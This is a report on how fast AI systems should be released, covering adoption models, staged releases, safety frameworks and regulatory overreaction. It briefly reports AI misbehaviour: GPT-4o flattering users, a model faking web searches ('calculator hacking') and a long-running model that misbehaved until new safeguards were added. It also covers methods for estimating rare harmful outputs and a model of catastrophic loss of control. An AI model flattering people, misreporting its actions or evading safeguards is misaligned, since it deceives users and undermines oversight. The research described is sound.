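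In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, if the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. They give two reasons for such slow adoption. A more powerful technology does more damage in a disaster, and when its long-run benefits are enormous, a few years' delay sacrifices relatively little. The result holds only if the damage in each sector would exceed what the technology produces there. When the damage is smaller, faster improvement justifies faster adoption. The example also assumes that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, which reduces the loss from waiting.

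In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) argues that waiting may teach people nothing if a harm shows only in real use. His model has two periods, and wider use in the first makes it more likely that any harm will show before the second. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period but has a 30% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 4 per period. One period of use has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2, so without learning nobody should adopt it. But if full use in the first period reveals whether AI is harmful, society can stop if it is and continue if it is not. The second period then has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, which brings the total to 0.5 if we ignore discounting. In this example, society should adopt AI at once, even though it expects a loss in the first period.

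If society cannot reverse adoption, Gans's conclusion depends on how beneficial society expects AI to be. A society that expects AI to be worth using should adopt it more slowly than if learning were impossible, because good news may come later. If it expects AI to be harmful, a small trial may still be worthwhile in case the results are good.

Gans's argument for speed requires evidence to arrive before the next decision. In the monthly example, no evidence arrives until month 9, so expanding in months 1, 2 and 3 adds harm without producing information in time to guide the next decision. The argument applies to the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, because the fault became obvious within days of wide use.

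Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) propose in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that developers test a system before release. Gans describes their beta test as a way to get information without general adoption, and says society can keep the cost low by involving as few people as possible. Guerreiro and colleagues find that compulsory testing alone is not enough, but that combining it with liability for harm comes close to the best outcome for society when testing costs are low. Their advice is strongest for harms that are common and quick to appear, since a small, short test would miss rare or slow ones.

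Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether going slowly is safe at all. (Gan and Gans are different economists.) The harm in question is a catastrophe in which people permanently lose control of AI. Part of the danger comes from each step to a stronger AI system, and taking the steps more slowly does not reduce it. The rest comes from operating the current system, and going slowly adds to it by prolonging that operation. A pause therefore helps only if safety research makes enough progress in the meantime:

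value of one month's pause = mA − w

Here m is the rate at which a month of safety research reduces later danger, A is the total danger still ahead, and w is the danger from running the current system for another month. If safety research achieves nothing, m is zero and the pause only adds danger.

Gan's numerical scenario lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. At the start, mA is about 0.119 and w is only 0.002, so a pause is well worth it. By month 16, a pause is no longer worthwhile, because the current system is already dangerous and little danger remains for new research to prevent. Pausing for 12 months at the start and moving the computing power for developing stronger systems to safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe to 15%. These figures rest on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how productive safety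 research is.

Gan also considers a regulator who promises to keep the monthly danger below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than a year. In the scenario, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any rule if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

| Model | How society gains from time or use | Advice on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Time alone shows whether a disaster is likely | Start slowly, then accelerate |
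| Gans | Use reveals harm | Go fast if adoption is reversible, otherwise adjust to expectations |
| Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles | A small test reveals harm | Test first, and make developers liable |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Use and time both reveal harm | Expand no faster than the regulator's information justifies |
| Gan | Time allows research that reduces harm | Pause early if safety research is productive |

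Much of the disagreement comes from these different assumptions about learning. Gans is right that someone has to use the system before anyone can learn about a rare, late harm, which is a reason to open a fairly large first stage promptly. Once that stage is large enough to reveal the harm, adding users provides no more information until the latency has passed, so the case for waiting becomes stronger than the case for expanding.

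### What GPT-2 and Claude Mythos could show

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing in plausible English. It withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. OpenAI staged the release by capability, publishing a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full version in November.

Each stage lasted about three months, long enough to see whether people quickly misused the smaller versions and to measure how convincing their text was. In a Cornell University survey, readers rated the credibility of the full version's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest version. This suggested that the full version would be little better at deceiving people. In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

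OpenAI's nine-month staged release was too short to show how years of cheap machine-written text would affect schools or public trust. It also gave OpenAI less control than it seemed to. Anyone could keep a copy of each released version, and in August two researchers outside OpenAI published a model as large as the one OpenAI was withholding.

Anthropic staged the release of Claude Mythos Preview by type of user. In April 2026, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability, it gave access only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

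The restricted stage lasted at most ten weeks, which was long enough to test the model's hacking skills because an attempt to break into a program succeeds or fails quickly. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, an outside review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI (2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in discovering them. The stage also gave defenders time to repair their software, which would have been useful even if Anthropic had learned nothing.

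But organisations chosen for their defensive work could not show what criminals would do with such a model, or how talking to it every day would affect an ordinary person. General release began to provide evidence on both, though only for a version restricted by safeguards. If Fable 5 causes a harm that takes nine months to appear, its first public users will begin to show it in March 2027.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

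Before they release a model, developers can estimate some of what a large stage would reveal. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each test question is to produce a bad answer, then examines how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of questions.

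In an invented example, the riskiest of 10 questions produces a bad answer once in 100 million tries, the riskiest of 100 once in 10,000, and the riskiest of 1,000 once in 100. Each tenfold increase in questions halves the number of zeros in the number of tries, from eight to four to two. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 questions will produce a bad answer once in 10 tries. Jones and colleagues found that real models often follow a pattern of this form, so they fit it to the ten riskiest test questions and extend it to larger numbers of questions.

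Researchers used 900 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological substances to forecast the highest risk among 90,000 such questions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. They tested forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of questions, whereas a popular chatbot answers billions a day. The method also assumes that the test questions resemble those that users will ask, but people who want dangerous answers will change their questions until one works.

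*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs fewer answers per question to estimate how often a model responds harmfully. The method uses a copy of the model altered to give harmful answers more often, then corrects for the alteration. Suppose the altered copy gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. The original's rate is then 0.20 / 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues estimated rates of about this size from 500 answers, whereas 500 answers from the original model would usually include no harmful ones.

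Their results also show that testing only one answer per request can greatly understate the risk. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took only its most likely response to each, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when they sampled 10,000 responses per request. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, so an outside tester could not apply it to a closed model without the company's help.

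*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI method for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use. Researchers take real ChatGPT conversations, remove the last answer, and have the new model write a replacement. An automated grader then counts the bad answers. The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

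When the rate of a misbehaviour later changed by at least half, the simulation had correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, its forecasts across 20 kinds of misbehaviour were not clearly better than assuming no change. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, which they may be able to fix.

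Sample size is a harder limit, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search for such failures step by step. They keep the prompts that produce the most extreme answers, generate similar ones, and repeat. If 10% of each new set of prompts passes a higher threshold than the last, the overall probability of passing the third threshold is 1 in 1,000. They needed as few as 200 tests to estimate how often a model produces extremely long answers. However, they warn that because an artificial procedure generates the prompts, the results are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

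These methods can detect harms that are visible in a model's answer, such as dangerous instructions, insecure code or flattery. Before anyone used the GPT-4o update, OpenAI could have used a suitable test to estimate how often it would flatter people, but not how many of those people would be dependent on the chatbot a year later. Williams and colleagues simulate only the next answer, so their method cannot show how a person changes over months of use.

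A forecast of behaviour can still help a company estimate committed harm if long-term study of an earlier system's users has shown what share of people who encounter that behaviour are eventually harmed.

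## Whether AI companies will release too much before harm shows

A company that estimates committed harm well might still release its system early and to everyone, without making any mistake. It might expect other people to bear the harm, fear losing users to a rival, or judge that the benefits are worth it. In the overshoot argument, the company instead fails to count the harm already on its way, and would have released more slowly if it had.

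A release can be excessive by the company's own standard or by society's. A company that misjudges the risks releases more than it would if it judged them correctly. When other people bear the harm or rivals pressure the company to release quickly, the release may be the company's best option and excessive only for society. If the company took a sensible risk for the sake of the benefits, the release isn't excessive, even if some harm follows.

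### What would tell the explanations apart

| Explanation | What the company's records would show | What would slow the release |
|---|---|---|
| Misperception of committed harm | No count of harm on the way, and surprise when it arrives | A count of that harm, with a limit based on it |
| Costs that fall on others | A count, or a decision not to make one, and expansion anyway | Liability for the harm |
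| Competition | Launches timed to match rivals' launches | A rule that binds every rival, or a secure lead |
| A reasoned bet | Estimates of benefit and harm made beforehand, with a plan for learning from use | Evidence that the harm exceeds the estimate |

All four explanations predict a fast release, so the speed of a release can't distinguish between them. A missing estimate of late harm is also ambiguous, because a company that won't pay for a harm has little reason to estimate it. Harms that do cost the company money are a better test. For example, if many users quit after a year because a product has stopped being good for them, the company loses their fees. A company that overlooked even this loss would probably be misjudging the delay. Moxnes's fishery owners made that kind of mistake even though they had no competitors.

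The lawsuits against OpenAI may provide another test, because they shift some of the cost of slow harms onto the company. If OpenAI begins to follow users for a year or more as the suits advance, that will suggest it had neglected these harms because others bore them. If the plaintiffs prove their claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings, that would be evidence against the explanation that the company simply didn't know about the risks.

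### The case for releasing early

OpenAI calls its approach *iterative deployment*, which means releasing a series of gradually stronger systems and learning from each. *How we think about safety and alignment*, which OpenAI published in early 2025, explains the reasons. The company once expected AI with human-level abilities to arrive in a sudden jump, so it held back GPT-2, which it now considers far too cautious for so weak a system. It now expects continuous progress and argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

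The case for early release is strongest when compared with the real alternative, in which a company keeps improving its systems in private. When it does release one, the public gets a much stronger system without having used the weaker ones, and any fault that only real use can reveal appears at a more dangerous level of ability. Schools, employers and courts also need time to adapt, and they can hardly start before a system is released.

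*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave a limited number of its own staff a model that could work unaided for long periods. The model misbehaved in ways that existing tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved its safeguards and then restored limited access.

Critics of precaution add that delay also harms people. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long argued that a strict rule against taking risks forbids every course of action, including doing nothing, because each carries risks. A student who would have learned algebra from a good AI tutor loses something if the tutor comes out two years later. Nobody will report that loss, and it is even harder to see than harm caused by a release. Benefits can also arrive late and build up, so a company that counts only delayed harm will release too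 little.

These are good reasons to let people use AI systems, but they don't settle how many people should use a new one in its first months. OpenAI's example is a staged release, in which the company learned from a small, closely watched group before it expanded. As with Gans's argument for speed, these reasons also depend on companies learning from one release before the next, and they will usually learn too late about a harm that takes a year to appear.

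Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected to the 2025 statement on related grounds. He thought it tilted the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). A company following that standard would ignore late harms almost by definition, because they are not immediate and the evidence comes after release. But the objection is somewhat unfair to the statement as a whole, because OpenAI also wrote that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and that it might limit some future systems to trusted users.

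### A model in which people adopt too much AI

The case against early, wide release doesn't require anyone to misjudge how long harm takes to appear. In *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, Battu (2026) models a world in which people use more AI than is good for society because using it erodes their ability to cope with unfamiliar problems.

Battu calls this ability *adaptive capacity* and treats it as a stock, z, between 0 and 1. People maintain it by exploring, which includes diagnosing problems themselves, trying alternatives and correcting their own mistakes. If AI supplies finished answers, people explore less. With Battu's illustrative numbers, exploration is s = 0.85 − 0.6a, where a is the intensity of AI use from 0 to 1, and capacity changes as follows:

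rate of change of z = 4sz²(1 − z) − (1 − s)z

The first term is the capacity that people build by exploring. It contains z² because people with little capacity left have less to build on, for example fewer mentors and established routines. The second term is the capacity they lose when they don't explore. Setting the rate of change to zero gives the level at which capacity settles and a threshold below which it falls to zero.

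| Intensity of AI use | Capacity settles at | Capacity dwindles to nothing if it starts below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Above 0.58 | 0 | Any level |

Moderate AI use reduces capacity relatively little, but just past an intensity of 0.58, capacity no longer has a stable upper level. Cutting back afterwards may not restore it. If capacity has fallen to 0.2, it recovers when people give up AI, but keeps falling if they only cut back to an intensity of 0.5. Apprenticeships or protected practice could raise capacity back above the threshold for recovery.

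Users in the model care mainly about how much AI helps them now. They give some weight to their future capacity, but society gives it more, because other people benefit from a person who can reason in public, train beginners and cope when conditions change. Battu proves (Proposition 5) that, under these assumptions, users choose more AI than is best for society. In the numerical illustration, society puts about 17 times as much weight on capacity as users do. Society's payoff is highest when the intensity of AI use is about 0.47, while users do best at full use. Moving from 0.47 to full use raises users' payoff from 0.89 to 1.04 but lowers society's from 1.20 to 1.04.

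Battu did not fit these numbers to data, so they cannot show that real use is excessive. The proposition also follows fairly directly from the assumption that users undervalue capacity. Battu's explanation of how capacity could collapse is more informative. People with little capacity still perform well on familiar tasks, so nothing might seem wrong for a long time before the collapse. A company that measured only its customers' output would see steady gains until conditions changed.

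The model supports the second explanation, that the harm falls on others. In the model, users understand how capacity changes and choose what suits them, and a company that sells to them is meeting real demand. The model also implies a remedy other than slower release. If an AI system encourages exploration, for example by asking users for their own diagnosis before it answers, more use raises capacity and the result reverses. This fits the trial with Turkish students, in which a chatbot that gave hints largely avoided the harm that an ordinary one did to exam results.

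### What the companies' safety frameworks count

AI companies' published safety frameworks are the best public evidence of which harms they have committed to consider before a release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for the dangers the company tracks most closely. One is that the harm must be "Instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or that nobody can feasibly remedy it. A slow harm therefore meets this criterion only if it is irremediable. The harm must also be severe, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

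Biological weapons and cyberattacks meet these criteria. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not and moved it out of the framework. The company still studies some harms outside the framework, including how its models affect users' emotional well-being.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that this framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. It also published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new laws in California and the European Union. The severe harms this second document covers include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses "arising from a single incident". A thousand separate breakdowns over a year would not obviously count as one incident.

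Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers an even narrower range of harms, namely catastrophic risks such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. Anthropic handles other harms through its rules for users and its research on social effects.

Anthropic and OpenAI both estimate harm that nobody has seen yet. They test what a model can do, work out how someone could misuse it and judge whether the safeguards are adequate. This is clearly right for biological weapons, since nobody should wait for the first case. But neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's 2026 framework requires an estimate of committed harm, that is, of how many people past use has already harmed without any sign so far.

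Anthropic could easily include an estimate of delayed harm in the Risk Report it publishes every three to six months. The report covers all its publicly available models, and in it Anthropic has to explain whether their benefits justify their risks. That explanation is close to the written record a company would leave if it had reasoned through the risks of a release. To cover slow harms as well, Anthropic would have to state how many people had used each model, for how long, and what late harm it expected from that use.

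The two documents also set no fixed waiting period. Both companies make some decisions depend on safeguards, which may take a week or a year to build. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models, but it considers an update unnecessary if a model's abilities have not materially changed, even though late harm can emerge from an unchanged model. OpenAI promises an update if a serious incident or other evidence materially undermines its case for the release, so the exception for unchanged models matters mainly for harms that arrive without a conspicuous incident.

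The documents also don't name an event that would require a company to withdraw a model. OpenAI comes closest by promising to record foreseeable conditions under which its justification for a release "may no longer hold". Those conditions could become triggers if OpenAI also committed to acting when they occurred. Anthropic (2026) notes that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, but this doesn't indicate when to expect a pause.

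The frameworks offer much clearer evidence about competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, citing a "collective action problem" in which developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if one developer paused while others carried on. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model when it is clearly ahead, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It also promises to delay if all its relevant competitors can make a strong case for safety and it cannot yet match them.

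OpenAI has a similar clause that lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must announce the change, keep its own protections stronger than the rival's, and not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

People who write such clauses have thought about the danger and decided that they cannot promise to hold back alone, which is the third explanation in the companies' own words. These clauses are weaker evidence than a confession would be, because a company has an interest in blaming its rivals for what it might have done anyway, and because Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, partly welcomed the change. It preferred honesty about constraints to promises that Anthropic would not keep, but it worried that other companies would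 use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### Ten million accounts in six weeks

Meta's Muse shows how quickly the number of people exposed to an AI system can outgrow the evidence about its harms. Muse is a personal agent, an AI system that acts on a user's behalf. It can send emails, book travel and sell a car, and users can connect it to their payments and health apps, according to Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent*. Meta announced it on 8 September in *Introducing Muse* (2026). By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

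On that day, no member of the public could have had a Muse account for more than 43 days. If people had signed up at a steady pace and kept using it, their use would have totaled about 590,000 person-years. Under the ideal conditions in the earlier monitoring example, Meta could then have detected a rise of about a third in an illness that affects 10 in 100,000 people a year. By late January 2027, it could detect a 10% rise under the same conditions. Rapid growth therefore helps a company discover harms that appear immediately.

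It doesn't help with a harm that takes 12 months to appear. The first evidence would come in September 2027, when about 85 million people would have accounts at the same steady pace. If the harm affected one in 10,000 of them, about 8,500 cases would already be bound to occur when the first one appeared. Nobody has shown that Muse causes such a harm. A wrongly booked flight is obvious within days, but it would take longer to notice that people had lost the habit of managing their own affairs.

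Meta may still have been right to release Muse. To use invented numbers, suppose that Muse is worth $5 a month to each of 10 million users, or $600 million a year, and that each case of a late harm costs $100,000. If the harm affects one user in 10,000, it costs $100 million in total and the release is well worth it. If it affects one in 1,000, it costs $1 billion and the release is a mistake. The user data would look the same in both cases after six weeks, so the decision would depend on what Meta believed about the risk beforehand.

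Muse also fits the explanations that involve incentives. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expects it to earn more revenue per user than Meta's apps (Bell, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*). Meta updated the underlying model six days before the launch. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) described the company as trying to keep pace with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which had all made major announcements that week. Launches can cluster by chance, so one crowded week is only slight evidence of a race.

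### Companies that held back

AI companies do not always release as fast as they can, as OpenAI showed when it slowed down in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported early signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be capable of extremely dangerous cyberattacks. A separate security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face had added to the company's concern. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, which it said greatly hurt its research. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time the company had paused aspects of development over safety.

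The pause was short, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra within weeks. But Fortune notes that OpenAI's written framework had already committed the company to pausing development once a model reached this level of danger. A written trigger can therefore influence a company under strong competitive pressure, so a trigger for late harms might work too.

Anthropic likewise restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April. Both companies were responding to hacking ability, which tests can reveal in days and which could embarrass or damage the company. Their caution shows that competition does not always push companies into a wide release, but it is weak evidence of how they treat harms that take a year to appear and fall mostly on other people.

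GPT-2 is a better counterexample because OpenAI held it back in 2019 based on a forecast of misuse, before any had occurred. OpenAI has since become less cautious about releases. This may be a reasonable response to the predicted harm not appearing during the staged release, or OpenAI may have become too confident because it didn't wait long enough for harm to appear.

### Whether slow harms get corrected too

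Companies can correct some faults quickly. Before OpenAI restored access to its long-running model, it added new safeguards and replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and that those they missed were all low in severity. In the several weeks after access resumed, it saw no serious evasion of the safeguards.

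There were few replays, and the model did not necessarily attempt the same misbehaviour each time, so they give only a rough idea of the improvement. Even so, the episode is evidence against the idea that companies let known faults accumulate. If companies fix faults this fast, a wide release might do little lasting damage.

A company can fix a fault quickly only if it can count how often the fault occurs, change the training and count again within weeks. If a harm took 12 months to appear, a company that released a new version every five months would have released two more before it learned anything about the first. It could not tell whether the second version had fixed the problem until 17 months after the first release.

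A company can avoid this delay by correcting a behaviour it believes leads to the harm, as OpenAI did when it reduced unsuitable answers in conversations about suicide, psychosis and emotional dependence. The correction was quick and probably useful, but it did not show whether fewer users became dependent or fell ill.

Insecure code suggests that having an easy test for a harm isn't enough to prevent it either. Anyone can check a program for known security flaws as soon as a model has written it, yet Veracode found in 2025 that newer and larger models produced flawed code about as often as older ones. Secure code may have been harder to teach. Developers of AI models may also have had more reason to make code work than to make it secure, because customers noticed at once whether a program worked but only much later, if ever, whether it was safe. The models have improved a great deal since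 then, and repeating the test would show whether the security of their code has improved too.

### An experiment on release decisions

Competition is the best-documented of the four explanations on current evidence, because two leading companies have written it into their policies. The fact that harm falls on others very likely matters too, since companies have paid little so far for slow harms. Misperception remains plausible, with strong support from experiments on beer, boats and factories, but the participants were not deciding whether to release an AI system. Paich and Sterman's students came closest, launching a new product and building too much capacity for it, but nobody in their simulated markets was harmed.

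An experiment could separate the explanations fairly cheaply. Each player would run an AI service for 20 simulated quarters and choose how many users to add each quarter, with harm appearing four quarters after first use. One group would bear the full cost of the harm, have no competitors, and know both the delay and the share of users harmed. If these players still expanded past the most profitable level, neither incentives nor missing information could explain it. Other groups would pay only part of the cost, or face rivals who could take their users. Another group would have a limit on expansion based on committed harm, to test whether this remedy works. The most informative players would be people who make release decisions at AI companies.

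Companies could also produce evidence without an experiment by publishing, before a release, how many users they expect a given slow harm to affect within a year, and then following a sample of users to check the estimate. A company that had weighed the risk and chosen to accept it would already have such an estimate. If it had none, an outsider could ask whether it had ever tried to make one, and what it would have done differently if the number had been high.

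## Whether regulators will act late and then too strongly

A regulator could demand such an estimate, but regulators face delays too. According to the overshoot argument, they will start late and then overcorrect. This combines three errors that can occur separately. A regulator *acts late* if its first measure takes effect well after it would first have been worthwhile. It *acts too strongly* if a measure costs society more than the harm it prevents. It *stacks* measures if it adds new ones before earlier ones have had time to work.

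A law passed late is not necessarily too strict, and even an early law can be. The beer game would lead us to expect a different error, stacking, in which a legislature adds new rules before earlier ones have had time to work, just as players in the game reorder before their first order arrives.

### Rules that are already on their way

A regulator's supply line consists mainly of rules it has adopted that do not yet apply. It also includes rules that apply but have not yet changed the figures, because harm from earlier exposure keeps appearing for a while. New rules are easier to count than committed harm because legislatures publish them with dates.

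Suppose a harm appears 12 months after exposure and there are 1,000 new cases a month (the numbers are invented). A legislature wants to cut that to 500. In January 2027 it adopts a rule that will halve the harm from new exposure and gives companies a year to comply. Every January it checks the latest monthly figure, and if the figure is still above 500, it adopts another rule of the same strength.

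| January | Latest monthly cases | Decision | Monthly cases once all adopted rules have worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1,000 | First rule | 500 |
| 2028 | 1,000 | Second rule | 250 |
| 2029 | 1,000 | Third rule | 125 |
| 2030 | 500 | None | 125 |
| 2031 | 250 | None | 125 |
| 2032 | 125 | None | 125 |

The first rule was enough to reach the target. The other two may still be justified if each prevented case matters a great deal, but the legislature never considered that. It adopted them because the first rule seemed to be failing.

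Unlike players in the beer game, legislatures can postpone or repeal a rule before it applies, and companies often comply early, which brings some of the benefit forward. But if the number of cases stays high, it can also mean that the rule has failed. Companies may have adapted to it and shifted the harm elsewhere, as Paz expects, and waiting would then be the wrong response. A regulator cannot tell a failed rule from a new one by the number of cases, so it would have to check exposure, for example by asking whether people still use the kind of system that the rule was meant to restrict.

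### Why regulators start late

David Collingridge described the basic difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies, workers and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Even a regulator that understood every delay perfectly would face this dilemma, so acting late is not by itself evidence of misjudgment.

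The dilemma is most severe for open-weight models, because the developer loses most of its control at release, before anyone could have evidence of harm from use. A company can still withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own computers, though users may object, as they did with GPT-4o.

Regulators who act early also risk targeting the wrong thing. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), legislators later added a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind that chatbots use.

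Collingridge proposed keeping mistakes small and easy to correct by introducing technologies in small steps and preferring designs that people can still change. Others favor a precautionary principle, which permits action before the evidence is complete. *Pandemics and the precautionary principle*, which discusses Sweden's Covid-19 inquiry, explains that some versions require precautions to be proportionate and others do not. Someone who would rather do too much than too little will not regard every unnecessary rule as a mistake, just as a homeowner does not regret buying fire insurance after a year without a fire.

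### Research on underreaction and overreaction

One theory in political science predicts long neglect followed by strong action even if the problem itself involves no delay. *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) reports that yearly changes in US federal budget categories from 1947 to 2003 were very small or very large far more often than a bell curve would predict. The changes would follow a bell curve if many causes of similar weight each nudged a budget, which fits the older view that governments adjust policy in small steps. Other researchers found similar patterns to the US ones in British, German and Danish budgets.

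Jones and Baumgartner attribute this pattern to limited attention. Policymakers receive more information than they can use, so they focus on one indicator and neglect the rest. Errors build up in the neglected areas until they are too large to ignore, and policymakers then rush to catch up. Institutional friction makes this worse. An American bill needs the support of two chambers and usually the president, so pressure can build for years before policy changes.

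A simulation of five indicators, each with 10,000 random values, illustrates the point. When the policymaker gives all five equal weight, the responses roughly follow a bell curve, with a kurtosis of 2.94. Kurtosis measures how much of the variation comes from extreme values, and a bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. When one indicator gets 80% of the weight and the others 5% each, the kurtosis rises to 5.65.

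Jones and Baumgartner describe policymakers as "continually underadjusting and then overcorrecting", but the budget data support the claim of underadjusting better than the claim of overcorrecting. If the need for regulation grows by 10 units a year and a parliament acts only when it is 50 units behind, it will pass nothing for four years and then a law worth 50 units in the fifth. Its record will look erratic, but none of its laws will be too strong. Showing that a burst of lawmaking was excessive requires measuring how much regulation the problem needed.

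The political scientist Moshe Maor has studied disproportionate policy responses for years. His *Disproportionate policy response* defines such a response as a poor fit between a policy's costs and benefits, or between its ends and means. It acknowledges that nobody can observe the proportionate response for comparison, so researchers must instead survey the public, carry out a cost-benefit analysis or compare results with expert standards. These methods may give different answers. *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* (Maor, 2019) therefore treats overreaction as both an objective fact and a matter of interpretation.

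Maor's account of the causes has also broadened. *Policy overreaction* (Maor 2012) built on the finding that many people trust their own judgment too much, which resembles Sterman's explanation. *Deliberate disproportionate policy response* (Maor 2021) argues that leaders often overreact or underreact on purpose, mostly when they are vulnerable to voters. A minister who knowingly overreacts to win an election has not misjudged a delay, and a better forecast of harm would not change the decision. Nobody knows whether governments overreact more often than they underreact.

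### Strict laws after disasters

Thalidomide, a sedative sold in West Germany from 1957, caused severe malformations in thousands of children before its maker withdrew it there in 1961. An American official had kept it off the US market, but Congress still tightened the law in 1962, requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without making them noticeably better. Critics replied that the number had begun to fall before 1962. Officials later reviewed about 3,400 products that had entered the market under the old law and judged roughly 1,000 ineffective. Patients had been paying for those drugs, and some had presumably gone without a treatment that worked.

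The response to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant looks more like stacking. The reactor's core partly melted, though little radiation escaped. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped licensing new plants for about a year and issued a long list of requirements, many of which forced companies to change reactors they were already building. In 1981 it set up a committee to screen further requirements because so many were piling up. Critics blame the rules for making nuclear power too expensive, but costs had been rising throughout the 1970s and utilities had begun cancelling orders before the accident. Unplanned shutdowns also became much rarer over the two decades after the accident, so the rules may have been worth having even if they were poorly coordinated.

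After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in July 2002. Its most disputed section made companies report on their internal financial controls and have an auditor check them, which cost far more than officials had expected. The legal scholar Roberta Romano argued that existing research gave little support to the Act's main provisions. John Coates, another legal scholar, thought the Act had probably made accounts more reliable and noted that its costs fell with time. Regulators simplified the audits in 2007, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted small companies from the auditor's check. If the law went too far, regulators and legislators took five to eight years to correct part of it.

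Covid-19 lockdowns are the most recent of these disputes. Hafsi and Baba (2022), in *Exploring the Process of Policy Overreaction*, studied the response in three countries and concluded that fear built up and spread, governments copied one another, and the result was a crisis with no easy way out. Imitation can explain how a policy spreads, but it does not show that the policy was wrong. In early 2020, infections in many places doubled every few days, while patients reached hospital a week or more after infection. If infections doubled every three days and patients took 12 days to reach hospital, there would be 16 times as many new infections as admissions suggested. A measure that seemed excessive given the hospital figures might therefore have been proportionate to the epidemic itself. *Incomplete assessments* recommends examining each pandemic policy for both overreaction and underreaction,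 including its wider effects.

The four disputes continue partly because critics and defenders of the rules count different things. Companies can add up what a rule costs them, but nobody can list the patients, investors or people living near a power plant who would have been harmed without it.

### Strong reactions and long delays

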